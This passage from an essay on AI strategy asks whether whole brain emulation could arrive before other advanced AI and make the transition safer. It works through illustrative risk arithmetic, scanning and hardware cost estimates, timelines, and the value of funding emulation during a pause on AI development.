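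Byrnes's distinction seems right, since a map of the hypothalamus is much less obviously useful to AI companies than a rule for how cortical synapses learn. But a whole-brain map includes the cortex, and he might be wrong that it would reveal little. Researchers could reduce this risk by first mapping the regions that supply drives. Byrnes estimates that these regions make up only about 4% of the human brain's volume, although researchers would still need to trace their connections to the rest of it.

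### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how these arguments fit together. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.20 if de novo AI comes first and 0.30 if neuromorphic AI comes first, because it might copy human abilities without human compassion. Suppose that introducing emulations carries a risk of 0.05, and that with their help the second transition carries a risk of 0.08. People face the second risk only if they survive the first, so the total risk with emulation first is

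0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.126

This is Eth's argument in numbers. Bostrom worries that emulations might not make the second transition any safer. The risk of that transition would then be 0.20, and the total risk would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24, which is worse than building de novo AI straight away. With these figures, pursuing emulation first is safer only if emulations reduce the risk of the second transition to below about 0.16.

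Now suppose that a research programme raises the chance of emulation coming first by e and the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first by n, and that both increases come out of the chance that de novo AI is first. The change in total risk is

e × (0.126 − 0.20) + n × (0.30 − 0.20)

If e is 0.01 and n is 0.02, this equals 0.00126, so the programme has increased the danger by about an eighth of a percentage point even though it has made the safest outcome more likely. The danger is unchanged when n is 0.74 times e.

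Eth supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't raise the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first at all. On these numbers, a small increase would be acceptable, so his condition is stricter than necessary. He also argues that some tools could meet it. Emulation and neuromorphic AI rely on similar knowledge, so they would probably become possible at around the same time, and a modest boost to a tool that mainly helps emulation could change which came first. He suggests nanoscale probes that record inside living neurons. The essay's argument, by contrast, suggests that n would be much larger than e for almost any programme that made real progress.

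Nobody has measured either quantity, and the result also depends on how dangerous neuromorphic AI is. If its risk were 0.22 instead of 0.30, the same programme would slightly reduce the total risk. The calculation also leaves out timing. A programme that made every kind of AI arrive sooner would leave less time for safety research, even if it didn't change which kind came first.

### Can emulation still come first?

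These arguments assume that emulation has a realistic chance of arriving before other kinds of AI. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites a 2014 forecast by Sandberg, which gave 2064 as the median year for the technology to first become available. It adds that researchers tend to think general AI will come by another route.

Max Schons, who wrote the 2026 Asimov Press essay on emulation, is more optimistic about the date. He estimates that a first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. The first human model might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. But he warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human model could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the end of the century.

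Schons is optimistic mostly because of progress in mapping. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's mistakes would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that better microscopy, protein barcodes and AI tracing could bring this down to about five years and $100 million.

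Scanning a human brain is still a far larger job. Djbinder calculates that it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion with today's best electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, but only if engineers can combine the best existing way of preparing tissue with faster microscopes that aren't yet sharp enough. Finishing in a year would then take 16,000 of these microscopes and more than a thousand laboratory workers.

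Djbinder expects general AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, or by about 2031 to 2036. That shorter estimate falls before even the optimistic date for a human emulation. The memo's claim that the two sets of forecasts have essentially no overlap is a little too strong, since some forecasters don't expect general AI until around the middle of the century. If they are right, and everything in Schons's plan goes well, emulation could come first. Betting on this means expecting emulation research to move as fast as its supporters hope while AI research, which is much better funded, slows down.

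Even the model Schons forecasts for the late 2040s might not be enough for the safety argument. Djbinder reads the forecast as describing a generic human brain that can't form lasting memories. Such a model could be very useful to neuroscientists, but it wouldn't be a copy of a particular trustworthy researcher, and it couldn't spend years learning how to make AI safe.

AI could speed up the work on emulation, but this helps emulation arrive first only if it speeds up emulation more than it speeds up AI research. Schons thinks many of the delays come from chemistry and handling tissue. If half of a project's time goes on physical work, making all the rest instantaneous would only halve the total time. AI researchers also have to wait for experiments, but theirs don't involve growing neurons or slicing brains.

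Much more money might change these dates. Djbinder agrees that emulation would arrive considerably sooner with spending on the scale of today's AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars, but thinks nobody is likely to spend that much before general AI arrives.

### The cost of running a person

The hardware required further weakens the lead-time argument. Djbinder estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. At the middle estimate of 20,000 chips, running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year.

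The number depends mainly on memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to store the current state of each one. In the memo's most expensive case this takes about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs

3,500,000 / 80 ≈ 44,000 chips

The cases that need less hardware assume that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person, which nobody has shown. All the cases assume that the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which saves computation because most synapses are idle at any moment. If it updated every synapse at every step, it might need as many as a million chips.

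Schons similarly estimates 20,000 chips, but for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons. He expects even that model to run slowly because its chips would spend most of their time moving data. Djbinder's model has more detailed neurons and learns, so the memo's hardware estimate may be too optimistic. Newer chips have more memory than the H100, so fewer would be needed.

Speed is a harder problem. With 10,000 updates for each second of brain time, an emulation that runs N times as fast as a person has to finish each one in

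100 / N microseconds

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds for each update, which leaves some time for exchanging signals with the other chips. At ten times human speed, it has only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. Djbinder therefore expects a limit of roughly five times human speed with current technology.

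At that speed, Salamon and Shulman's four-year lead would give each emulation 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. That would still be valuable, but few emulations could run. By the memo's forecast, the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. A project with 1% of them could run about 20 emulations, which would do 400 person-years of thinking during the lead. A hundred ordinary researchers would do as much in four years at a tiny fraction of the cost.

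Emulations would also have to compete with other kinds of AI. Djbinder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed to emulate one person could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model. A project would choose the emulation only if it needed something the models couldn't provide, such as a particular person's judgement, and was confident the emulation had preserved it.

Future hardware could change these figures. Salamon imagined computing power accumulating for years before anyone could emulate a brain, and chips designed for emulation might be much faster than H100s. But hardware would accumulate this way only if emulation arrived late, which would leave more time for de novo AI to come first.

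### Emulation soon after general AI

General AI might itself make emulation possible, a route that Salamon also mentioned. The AI would have to be safe enough to use but not yet so powerful that emulations could no longer affect what happened next. Djbinder thinks that window would probably be too short, because even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for biology:

| Step | What would take time | Estimate |
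|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons and synapses change | Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least two batches | 3 to 12 months |
| Testing the method on a mouse | Researchers would have to scan its whole brain, emulate it, check its behaviour and correct mistakes | 2 to 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | Machines would have to preserve, slice, expand, stain and photograph the tissue | 2 to 4 months |

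The steps mostly have to happen in order, and together they take 7 to 20 months. Djbinder says that about six months might be possible if nearly everything worked the first time, but that more than a year is more realistic. Very good molecular simulations could replace some of the laboratory work, though researchers would still want to check them against at least one batch of real neurons.

Scanning destroys the brain, which is also a strong reason not to hurry. If researchers later discovered that they had failed to record an important molecule, they couldn't scan the same brain again. A careful team would want to test the method on several mice, and perhaps on monkeys, before asking a person to undergo a fatal scan. It would also want to watch the emulated animals for a long time, because faults in learning may take months to appear.

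A year could be a very long time after general AI arrives, even though it is short in ordinary research. The companies that built the AI would have to leave it roughly unchanged while they waited for a slower and more expensive kind of mind. They would be most likely to do this if governments required it.

### If governments paused AI development

Emulation could still matter mainly if AI development is paused. MIRI, which published Salamon's talk, now campaigns mainly for an international halt to developing AI smarter than people, not for uploading. Individual researchers there have taken an interest in emulation. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI spoke at a workshop on the subject and joined Sandberg in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about an ambitious uploading plan, but her participation isn't evidence that MIRI supports the plan.

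Djbinder tries to calculate whether funding emulation now would pay off in a pause. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that building an emulation takes T months, and that earlier funding saves Δ months. The funding makes a difference only if the pause collapses during the time saved. The chance of this is roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. If the pause is very stable, emulation will arrive in time anyway. If it is very unstable, it will collapse long before emulation is ready. The funding is most useful in between, when the pause lasts on average about as long as the emulation takes to build.

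In the memo, Djbinder assumes a building time of 12 months and estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would save about nine days. Even with the most favourable value of h, the chance that this would make the difference is less than 1%, and Djbinder settles on 0.3%. Djbinder also assumes a 1% chance that the world both pauses AI and has a real use for emulations, and that having them would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million, which Djbinder considers a poor use of $100 million.

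This calculation applies only to a pause that starts once someone has AI at or near human level, because building an emulation in 12 months requires that AI's help. If governments stopped development before then, emulation might take decades, and earlier funding could save years instead of days. Suppose a pause has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and more research would shorten the wait for emulation from 25 years to 20. The chance that the pause lasts long enough would rise from about 28% to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show that djbinder's argument is much weaker for a pause that starts early and is meant to last for a generation.

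A long pause would also give researchers time to do the work in a sensible order. They could observe emulated mice for years, and a government could ask volunteers for consent without worrying that a rival was about to build something worse. Emulations would still run slowly and cost a lot, but they would not have to compete with increasingly capable AI.

However, partial emulations would be more dangerous during a pause than they are now. While AI companies are making rapid progress, a leaked idea from neuroscience may not change much. If they had stopped, the same idea could let somebody restart in secret with less computing power than before. A treaty that limited large collections of chips would do little to stop a small team that had learned how the cortex works. Governments would therefore have to decide which parts of emulation research to allow. They might permit maps of the circuits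 behind human drives while restricting work on how the cortex learns, and they would need a rule for requests to run an emulated mouse.
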